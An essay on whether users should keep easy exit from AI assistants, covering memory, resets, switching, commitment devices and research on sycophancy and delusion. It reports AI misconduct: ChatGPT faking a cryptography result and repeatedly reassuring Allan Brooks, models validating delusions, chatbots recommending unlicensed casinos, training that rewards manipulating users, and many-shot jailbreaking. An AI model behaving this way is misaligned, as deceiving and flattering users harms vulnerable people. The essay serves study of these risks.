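# Easy exit from AI assistants as a protection users should not trade away

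## What it means to leave an AI assistant, and why commitments collide with it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, holds the user's account and data. All three assistants can also keep a memory of stored facts, summaries or searchable past chats that carries over between conversations. Exit is anything a user does to end or escape an assistant's influence, from closing a conversation to moving to a rival. It usually takes a few minutes. That ease protects users from an assistant that serves them badly, but it also makes the assistant poorly suited to holding them to their commitments.

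Suppose a user who has been losing money on online betting asks an assistant to refuse all help with it for six months, and the assistant agrees. The term is realistic, since people generally need at least six months to deal with problem gambling, according to *Self-exclusion in social responsibility*, guidance from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission. In week three, with a match about to start, the user wants to bet.

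Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) open *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a very similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that and help her order a meal like a burger and fries. They find it unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her current one. In practice, the betting user doesn't need to wait for an answer, because there are four ways to leave the assistant that made the promise.

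### Four ways of leaving

The lightest way to leave is to end the conversation. A new one opens without the text of the old, including the user's request and the assistant's agreement to it. The saved chat and any memory the assistant formed from it remain, so the assistant may refuse again next time. A user can get around that too. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a temporary chat with an "unpersonalized" setting, which uses no existing memories or custom instructions.

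Deleting memory removes the stored note that this user wants no help with betting, but not the chat in which the user made that request. OpenAI tells people who want a saved fact gone to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude also keeps the two separate. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it. Any of these deletions may be incomplete in practice.

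A reset goes further. The user starts again with the same provider, but without the earlier conversations or memory. Claude has a button that permanently deletes all memories, but the user must delete past chats separately, and the account remains. Keeping old chats can undo a reset. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off, keeps the old chats and later turns memory back on, the system may form new memories from those chats, including the betting promise.

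Claude also lets users pause memory, which would suit the bettor better than a reset. Anthropic says Claude keeps existing memory during a pause but does not use it, and does not later add conversations held during the pause. The bettor could pause memory on Saturday, get help with the bet and unpause on Sunday. The memory would still contain the resolution but have no record of the lapse.

Switching means moving to a different provider. The old assistant loses its influence over the user, though the old account and its data remain until the user closes it. The user decides whether to bring the commitment along. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, including instructions such as "never do Y". The user then pastes the list into Claude and can delete any line before doing so. Google's *Import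 from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* offers a similar route for memory and whole chat histories, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Portability, the ability to take chats or memory from one assistant to another, lets users carry a commitment across but doesn't require them to.

### Why people bind themselves

The standard example of what the bettor is attempting comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he also wants to get home. On Circe's advice, he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and keep rowing until they have passed the island. The plan works because he cannot call it off while the song lasts, and because the crew want to get home as much as he does. An assistant that holds a user to a promise has the crew's role, but nothing guarantees that it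 shares the user's aims.

Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the theory and evidence, defines one as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices harder, perhaps impossible, to help that person carry out their own plans. Because the definition includes motive, cutting up a credit card to curb one's spending counts, but buying a concert ticket early usually does not.

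Why would anyone want fewer options? The usual explanation is present bias, the extra pull of rewards that are immediate. In the most common model, a person at time $t$ values what lies ahead as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is the pleasure or pain of the present period, $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and $\beta$ is an additional discount on all later periods. If $\beta$ equals 1, there is no present bias.

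Suppose a bet brings excitement worth 6 on the night and losses and regret worth 10 afterwards, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. Three weeks ahead, both lie in the future, so the user halves both, values the bet at 3 − 5 = −2, and resolves not to bet. On the night, the excitement counts in full, while the losses and regret still count for half. The bet is now worth 6 − 5 = +1, so the user takes it, despite having learned nothing new.

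Some people do answer survey questions this way. Bryan and colleagues report a study of microfinance clients in the Philippines, who chose between 200 pesos now and 250 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Across several versions of the question, 28% were impatient about the near choice and patient about the distant one. A study in India that used real money found the same pattern in 20%. Present bias could explain these answers, but people may also take the larger sum in the distant choice because six and seven months seem much the same to them.

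### Soft and hard commitments

Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a spectrum according to the penalty for breaking them. At the soft end, the penalty is only psychological, as with a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". At the hard end, the penalty is so high that the person effectively has no choice. For AI assistants, it is useful to draw the line close to the hard end and call a commitment hard if the user cannot cancel it at will before a set time or until a set condition is met.

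In the betting example, the temptation to bet wins by 1. The user still bets if the embarrassment of breaking the promise that night subtracts 0.5, but stays home if it subtracts 1.5. A soft commitment can therefore work when the temptation is weak or the embarrassment strong, and there is evidence that some do. Fennell, in *Personalizing Precommitment*, describes an experiment in rural India that sealed part of labourers' wages in envelopes as savings. Households saved more when the money was split between two envelopes, although nothing stopped them from opening both.

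Designers of software meant to curb screen time have met the same trade-off. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work in which weak limits were easy to override and strict ones led people to abandon the tool. The study's app let 46 people switch at will between a search-first version of YouTube and one that led with recommendations. Over three weeks, being able to switch made users more satisfied and brought their viewing closer to their goals. But distracting videos are a milder temptation than a betting habit, and people who misjudge their self-control will tend to pick a commitment too weak to hold them.

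A promise that an AI assistant holds a user to is a fairly soft commitment, whatever its wording, because it can be no stronger than the effort needed for the easiest way out. If opening a new chat takes the bettor 0.2 units of effort, the promise is no stronger than that, however firmly the assistant would have refused in the old chat.

Gamstop, a free scheme that lets people in Great Britain shut themselves out of online gambling, is a hard commitment to compare this with. Every licensed operator has had to belong to it since March 2020. A person proves their identity and chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years. Under its terms of use, Gamstop will not lift the exclusion before that period ends (Gamstop, 2026). After that, the person must ask for it to be lifted and wait at least another 24 hours.

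Gamstop does not cover operators without a British licence, and the scheme describes itself as "not foolproof". AI assistants can direct people to those operators. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, report a test of seven leading chatbots. When reporters asked for casinos outside Gamstop, all seven recommended some, although Claude was the most likely across the whole test to avoid naming unlicensed sites. Someone who has already signed up to Gamstop therefore has a sensible reason to want their self-exclusion to bind their assistant and its rivals too.

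A user can break the promise by leaving the assistant in any of the four ways, so a user who is serious about the six months might ask the provider to block all four.

| Way of leaving | How it frees the user to bet | What closing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | A new or temporary chat opens without the refusal | The refusal covers every chat on the account, temporary ones included |
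| Delete memory | The stored refusal disappears | The provider locks that entry until the six months are up |
| Reset | The assistant has no earlier chat or memory to consult | The provider keeps the refusal outside memory, tied to the account or to a verified identity |
| Switch | The rival has no record of the request | Providers share a register, as licensed betting operators do through Gamstop |

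The requirements increase quickly down the table. Covering every chat takes a change of settings, but stopping a determined user from switching would take identity checks and cooperation between competitors. It would also share a record of the user's weakness much more widely.

### The argument for keeping exit easy

The case against closing these exits runs as follows.

1. Assistants may be manipulative or misaligned. A manipulative assistant influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, and a misaligned one pursues aims its user did not ask for and would not endorse. An assistant may also put its provider's revenue first, a motive that "How a commitment feature can become a way to keep customers" examines.
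2. Users often cannot tell in advance which assistants will behave this way. "Why a manipulated user may not want to leave" tests this, and asks whether they can tell even afterwards.
3. Leaving limits the damage. Three parts test this: "How a fresh start can break an assistant's influence", "How the possibility of leaving restrains providers" and "What deleting memory and switching achieve in practice".
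4. A credible commitment closes some ways of leaving. "Which limits on leaving a user may reasonably accept" asks how many it really has to close.
5. So the commitment has a hidden price: the user gives up some protection against the assistant along with the freedom to bet. "What a hard-to-escape commitment gains and what it costs" weighs that price, and "How far the case for easy exit holds" judges the argument as a whole.

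The suspicion in premise 1 can be justified even if nobody intends harm. Carroll and colleagues show how ordinary training objectives can reward an assistant for changing what its user wants. In their toy example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. In a similar example, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about food. Premise 2 is plausible because Alice ends up content, and she could not tell from her own satisfaction that anything was wrong.

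Holding an assistant to the user's original wishes does not remove the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, serving those preferences means giving him conspiracy theories indefinitely. A promise made under an assistant's influence would preserve that influence in the same way.

A commitment also assumes that the earlier self knows better than the later one. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training session. The contract helps her only if the penalty is enough to keep her running and she was right beforehand that the run was worth the effort. Midway through, she may well know more about that effort than she did at the start. The bettor in week three probably knows nothing new about betting, but has three more weeks' experience of the assistant.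 A commitment that discounts the later self's judgment about betting can easily discount its judgment about the assistant too.

### The case for being bound

One objection to easy exit is that people have good reason to bind themselves, and a tool that always yields is of little use to them. In one study that Bryan and colleagues cite, 52% of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions were confident of success, but only 12% succeeded. Many people respond by looking for something stricter than a resolution. In July 2026, Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people under self-exclusion from online gambling. More than half had chosen the five-year maximum, and only a quarter had chosen the six-month minimum.

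Strictness also seems to help commitment schemes succeed. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online learning platform that admitted only learners who had a current booking for a study session. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier trial of scheduling without enforcement had found no effect. The two took place in different settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

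A defender of binding can add that the harm from betting is more certain than the harm from manipulation by the assistant. The bettor knows from experience how much they can lose on a Saturday when nothing stops them, while many users may never encounter a manipulative assistant. Telling the bettor to keep every exit open for safety leaves them exposed to the one harm they have already identified and asked for help with.

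## How a fresh start can break an assistant's influence

A fresh start breaks an assistant's influence only if it removes what sustains that influence. Part of the influence depends on the earlier conversation, because what the assistant writes in week three follows from what it and the user wrote in weeks one and two. A reset removes that text, but it doesn't change the beliefs the user has formed by then or the tendencies the model has from its training.

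### How a conversation builds on itself

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The model keeps no impression of the user between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the assistant's software combines the conversation so far, any stored memory it has retrieved and the new message into one input, and the model continues that text. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), the first ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out of the input. Some newer models accept more than a million tokens.

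Models adapt to patterns in their input without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets an assistant pick up a user's tone or preferred format, but it can pick up a false belief just as easily. Suppose a user floats an odd theory and the assistant calls it insightful. That praise becomes part of the input. The user then states the theory more boldly, and the assistant's next reply continues a conversation in which both sides already treat it as serious. After a hundred rounds, a sceptical reply would clash with nearly everything before it.

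Attackers use the same property on purpose. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Nicholls and colleagues give as a parallel, an attacker fills the input with examples of behaviour the model should refuse. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to produce another. A user with a growing delusion may do something similar without meaning to.

A fresh start also changes the user. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking to model how user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. In their model, influence builds up but also decays. If that is right, even a few days away from the assistant should weaken its influence somewhat.

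Resetting the assistant or switching to a new one empties the input, so the model has only the next message to work from. The user decides what that message contains, and can type the whole theory from the earlier conversation back in.

### Allan Brooks and the second opinion

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his son. He had no history of mental illness. When Brooks said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT praised the idea, and within days the conversation had produced a supposed theory of numbers that change over time. The New York Times later analysed his full chat history, and DT Next carries its account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

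ChatGPT then reported that the theory had broken the encryption that protects global payments. It had faked this result after its real code made little progress. Brooks wrote to security agencies and cryptographers at ChatGPT's urging, and he came to believe that agents were watching him. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over three weeks, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. He skipped meals and his work suffered.

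Brooks had doubts all along and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that on 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation. That was close to the truth, but ChatGPT denied it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to whatever scene is already under way. The model processed Brooks's questions as a continuation of a very long conversation that treated him as a genius who had made a discovery.

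The delusion ended on 24 May. Brooks was bothered that dozens of experts had not answered him, so he opened a new chat with Google's Gemini, which he already used at work, and described what he and ChatGPT had supposedly achieved. Gemini put the chances of it being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks argued, taking Gemini's objections to ChatGPT and ChatGPT's rebuttals to Gemini. After about 30 minutes he no longer believed in the theory, and ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

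The Times reporters tested whether Gemini was the better product by having Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 pick up Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT partway through. Wherever they joined, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. In response to a message in which Brooks said he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both assistants confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. According to the reporters, Gemini succeeded on 24 May because it received the whole fantastic story in one message, instead of helping to build it piece by piece.

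The test was small. The reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages of context each time, out of more than 5,000 exchanges. They also used the programming interface for software developers, which can behave differently from the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the apps in which people hold these conversations. The reporters describe no trial in which a fresh ChatGPT received the question that Brooks put to Gemini. That trial would best separate the effect of a fresh view from the effect of a new brand.

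According to Milton, Brooks had already tried Gemini once, around 17 May, and it had not helped. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would have an almost unprecedented mind, and ChatGPT heartily agreed. Brooks later realised that his prompts had been leading. On 24 May he asked Gemini a neutral, hypothetical question about how likely such a discovery was to be wrong, and got the opposite result.

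A new chat worked for Brooks once he asked a question that left room for the answer "no", which he was also readier to hear by then. Changing brands had not been enough, and a new assistant without the ChatGPT history probably had not been either, because on 17 May he brought the premise with him. A user who feels no doubt has little reason to ask anyone a neutral question.

### Five models and one simulated user

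In April 2026, Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London published the most direct controlled test of how accumulated context affects a model's replies. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a long conversation with an earlier GPT-5 model. The team then gave that conversation to five models as if it were their own. Each model answered 12 test messages under three conditions: with no prior conversation, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. The models answered four more messages only after the full conversation, because those messages made sense only at the end of the story. In one test message Lee says he wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposes cutting off his family.

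Human coders, who did not know which model had written each reply, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly it showed behaviours such as accepting the delusion or directing Lee to outside help. The team averaged these ratings into a risk score and a safety score.

| Model | With no prior conversation | With the delusional conversation | What a reset would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk 0.77 | Risk 2.12 after 116 turns | Help a great deal |
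| Gemini 3 Pro | Risk 0.90 | Risk 2.08 after 116 turns | Help a great deal |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Risk 1.65 | No significant change | Help little |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Safety 1.71 | Safety 2.71 after 50 turns | Remove useful warning signs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Safety 1.96 | Safety 2.79 after 50 turns, 2.47 after 116 | Remove useful warning signs |

The numbers for GPT-4o and Gemini match what Brooks went through. When Lee asked Gemini whether it was sending thoughts into his head, it said no when the conversation was new and yes after 116 turns. Grok was largely unsafe from the start, and its first reply to Lee's plan to cut off his family gave him instructions for doing so.

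The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest that a reset is not always a safe default, because their replies became more protective as the evidence of Lee's illness built up. When Lee asked for ways to test whether reality was a simulation, GPT-5.2 offered some perceptual tests if there had been no earlier conversation, but refused after 50 turns. A user who cleared the conversation at that point would get the more permissive answer, so someone looking for agreement can use a reset to avoid the more cautious replies.

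This result may not generalise, because the study used one invented conversation and a single reply for almost every combination of model, message and length. Four of its models date from late 2025 and the fifth, GPT-4o, from May 2024. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and for building its conversation adaptively instead of from a fixed script.

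Results from real transcripts are less encouraging. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and had each model write the next reply after each user message. An automated judge then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing romantic feelings.

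The researchers measured the effect of conversation length by adding back earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.2, every additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and behaviour that encourages a bond with the user by about 6. Flattery did not measurably change. These increases remained after the researchers controlled for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier replies.

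Lee's symptoms were pronounced and escalated on schedule, which may have made them easier for the safer models to recognise than symptoms in a real, rambling conversation. Long context still looks more likely to weaken a model's safeguards than to strengthen them, though the exceptions matter to the users concerned.

*DelusionEval* gave GPT-4o the same histories again, with nothing reset, and found delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. The researchers had deliberately selected harmful conversations, so a second attempt was likely to look better. Similarly, people tend to look for another assistant when the old one is at its worst, so some of the improvement they see after switching may have happened anyway.

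### What stored memory adds

Most users will never have a conversation like Lee's. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of giving good advice, is much more common. Stored memory seems to worsen it more than the conversations the memory was drawn from.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user might be at fault. A memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the sycophancy rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini.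 The raw chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively.

The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the raw chats but not with the profiles, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than anything in the profile.

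A later experiment points to another cause. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals. They then asked the model a related question, giving it the full conversation, a few notes extracted by a commercial memory system, or no context. They measured how often a model that answered correctly without context switched to the user's mistake when given the conversation or the notes.

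On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% throughout. The notes averaged only 1.3 entries and 47 tokens per moral question. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the effect to Mem0 keeping the user's opinion but dropping the assistant's correction of it when it extracts notes.

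Memories other than stored opinions can also trigger sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of test cases for memory-driven sycophancy, includes memories about a user's identity and memories that credit the user with expertise. If ChatGPT had stored a note that Brooks was a pioneering mathematician, it would have belonged in the expertise group.

These findings change the ranking of the exits. Ending a conversation leaves the memory in place, so a user who opens a new chat may replace a full record, including the assistant's objections, with a short note of their own opinions, which could make flattery worse. Toner made a related point about Brooks, that a new chat isn't really a fresh start when memory across chats is switched on. A temporary chat that uses no memory, or a reset that deletes it, is therefore much more useful than a new conversation. Moving the memory to a new provider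 would leave the problem in place.

Another, less drastic remedy than a reset is for the user to accept a correction and say so. In simulated conversations where users did this, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But users have to know they were wrong before they can say so, and Brooks needed an outside view to find that out.

Bensal and colleagues tested memory products that companies build into their own software, and Jain and colleagues wrote their own extraction prompts. Neither study tested the memory features inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which may keep more of the assistant's side of the conversation.

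### Influence that needs no history

Research on political persuasion mostly suggests that influence does not grow with shared history, contrary to the evidence discussed so far. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

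If that result holds generally, deleting eight weeks of slanted chats protects a user from very little, because it undoes an effect of only one point. The danger lies in the single open conversation, where the useful exit is the simplest one, since the user can see what is going on and close the window. Velez and colleagues make much the same argument in saying that chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

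However, the experiment's covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, and only when the subject arose. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks and built on his ideas, eventually for more than ten hours a day. Weak results for covert opposition are therefore poor evidence about how strongly constant agreement influences people, which is the kind of influence the context and memory studies measured.

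Personal data also seems to make an assistant only a little more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the individual nor letting the person talk with the AI was much more effective than one generic message. The evidence on conversation conflicts, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and that the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%.

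Even where conversation helps an assistant persuade, the advantage need not come from knowing the user. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Their advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. Experts who had trained against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. A reset doesn't remove this kind of advantage, because a model can quickly produce many arguments for someone it knows nothing about.

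A reset also doesn't change what the user has already come to believe. In the study that measured the value of conversation, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

A second view can shift the user's opinion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, belief rose substantially, and a later correction reversed the rise. This fits the Brooks case. He changed his mind when a new chat gave him reasons he could test against ChatGPT's replies. A new chat alone was not enough, since he had opened one a week earlier without changing his mind.

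Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. That may well be right about the average user's politics. But severe cases like Brooks's are rare, not negligible. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which at 900 million users would be about 630,000 people. Nobody yet knows how many of them the chatbot made worse. Still, most users would lose little from a reset, and it could greatly help a small minority.

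### When the new assistant has the same fault

A second opinion is less useful if the second assistant tends to make the same mistakes. Every family of models that Moore and colleagues tested showed delusion-linked behaviour. All five models in Jain and colleagues' study were sycophantic even with no context, at rates from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and a reset cannot bring a model below that starting rate.

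How much a second assistant helps depends on how far its failures overlap with the first's. With no context, GPT-5.1 wrongly reassured the user 41% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, a user who asked both would get two false reassurances in about 12% of cases. If Gemini failed only on questions where GPT-5.1 also failed, that figure would be 30%, and a user whom GPT-5.1 had falsely reassured would get a second false reassurance from Gemini nearly three times in four. Jain and colleagues do not report the overlap, but there is reason to expect some, because providers train their models partly on human ratings and people tend to rate flattery highly.

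Rates of delusional behaviour differ widely between models, even those from the same company. In *DelusionEval*, it appeared in 50.3% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 15.6% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 64.1% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and brought the conversation along would probably have been worse off, while one who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would have gained.

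A second opinion from a friend or relative can fail if the user takes it back to the chatbot, even though that person does not share the chatbot's training. Brooks's older brother visited, was shocked and told him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT what his brother had said, it argued that his brother was mistaken, and Brooks believed it.

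## How the possibility of leaving restrains providers

Brooks benefited from moving to Gemini. The possibility of such moves can also help users who stay, because a provider that expects to lose customers when its assistant gets worse has a reason to keep it good. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a product or an organisation deteriorates, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company loses revenue when customers exit, but it doesn't learn from their leaving what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes time and effort, and the company may ignore it.

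A complaint carries more weight if the company knows the person complaining can leave. But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because people who can easily leave have little reason to argue, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which remained poor despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to press for improvements had moved their goods to the roads, and public money covered the railways' losses, so managers felt little pressure to improve.

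ChatGPT users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model many of them were fond of. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protest but retired it about six months later, in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the protest, which ran under the hashtag #keep4o. The posts don't show how many protesters would have cancelled, so it is unclear whether OpenAI restored the model because of the complaints or the prospect of lost subscriptions.

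A user bound to one assistant for six months can only complain. Being unable to leave may make the user complain more, which counts slightly in favour of binding, but it also gives the provider less reason to listen.

### How much worse a service can get before users leave

A simple condition describes when a user stays:

$$v \ge r - s$$

Here $v$ is the value of the current assistant to the user, $r$ is the value of the best rival, and $s$ is the switching cost. If the two assistants start out equally good, the provider can make its assistant worse by up to $s$ before the user has a reason to leave.

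Suppose each assistant is worth 10 to a user over the coming year, and the user would lose 3 by switching. The user stays until the current assistant's value drops below 7. Anything that makes switching easier, such as a tool for importing memory, reduces how far that value can fall before the user leaves. Wu cites Engels (2016) for the same point about platforms in general, that users who cannot take their data with them have less bargaining power when the service changes.

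A hard commitment widens the margin. If the bettor would forfeit a deposit worth 8 by leaving, the switching cost rises from 3 to 11. The bettor now stays until the assistant's value falls below −1, and so may keep using an assistant that does more harm than good.

The condition also assumes that users know what their assistant is worth to them. Suppose a provider earns 20 a year from each user and is considering a change that would make its assistant worth 5 less to them, such as steering them towards products that pay it a commission. The change would bring in another 4 from each user who stays. If a share $p$ of users notice and all of them leave, the provider earns $(1-p) \times 24$ per original user. That is 18 if a quarter of users notice, which is less than the original 20, but 21.6 if only a tenth do. The provider breaks even when one user in six notices. If fewer notice, the threat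 of exit does not deter it, even if leaving is free and effortless.

How many people notice a decline depends on what has got worse. A slow app or a clumsy menu is obvious, and users care a good deal about such things. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which ChatGPT users rated the interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better output. A slight slant in the advice is much harder to notice. Users may not even know which model is advising them. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

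### A theorem about competing assistants

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, competition could protect users even if every assistant on the market were misaligned. In its model, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing a fact that determines which action is best. Several assistants have information she lacks, and each provider has its own preferences about what she does. The providers decide how their assistants will converse, then Alice sees what they have decided and uses the assistants as well as she can. The paper analyses how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing its own assistant while the others stay the same.

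The central condition is that some blend of the providers' aims comes close to Alice's own. Formally, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $u_A$ is Alice's utility, $U_i$ is that of provider $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest remaining mismatch. Mathematicians call the set of all such blends the convex hull of the providers' utilities. Imagine a doctor whose two assistants belong to rival drug companies. Both favour good treatment, but each also favours its owner's drug at the expense of the other's. Neither is well aligned with the doctor, yet their biases cancel out in the average.

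Collina and colleagues work through another two-provider case, in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge's score for each outcome is the sum of the two lawyers' scores.

| Outcome | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

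Suppose two-thirds of defendants are guilty and each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence calls every innocent client innocent, and half the guilty ones too. A client who is called innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if the judge always learned the truth.

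This can't last once the lawyers take account of each other. The prosecutor averages only 2/3 because half of the guilty go free. Revealing the truth would raise that average to 4/3, so the prosecutor reveals it purely out of self-interest.

The general proof uses the same idea. If Alice were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant, giving her that assistant would raise the weighted total of the providers' utilities. At least one provider would therefore gain by offering it, so the situation would not be an equilibrium. Alice doesn't need to know the weights or which provider would gain.

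Collina and colleagues prove three main versions of their result. In one, Alice consults every assistant, and a perfectly aligned one could have taught her the best action. Her utility is then within $2\varepsilon$ of what that assistant would have given her. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, a mismatch of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers her utility by at most 0.1.

Another version lets Alice be less than perfectly rational. She reports her beliefs honestly and picks better actions more often than worse ones. An aligned assistant then needs to teach her only roughly how good each action is. This version requires her information and the assistants' to overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other, and it adds further losses to the bound.

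In the most realistic version, Alice tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. Her outcome is again within $2\varepsilon$ of what she would get with a perfectly aligned assistant, and this time that holds even if such an assistant could not have taught her the best action.

The researchers tested the blending condition by rewording one prompt 100 times and having a model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each wording. The best weighted blend had about 52% less error than the best single version. With film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. However, the "human" judgments in the ethics test came from the same model under the original prompt, which probably made them easier to match. The film ratings came from real people. So did the responses in a set of opinion polls, where blends of different models also beat the best single model.

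They also computed equilibria for small invented markets with up to six providers. Alice always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider brought a significant gain.

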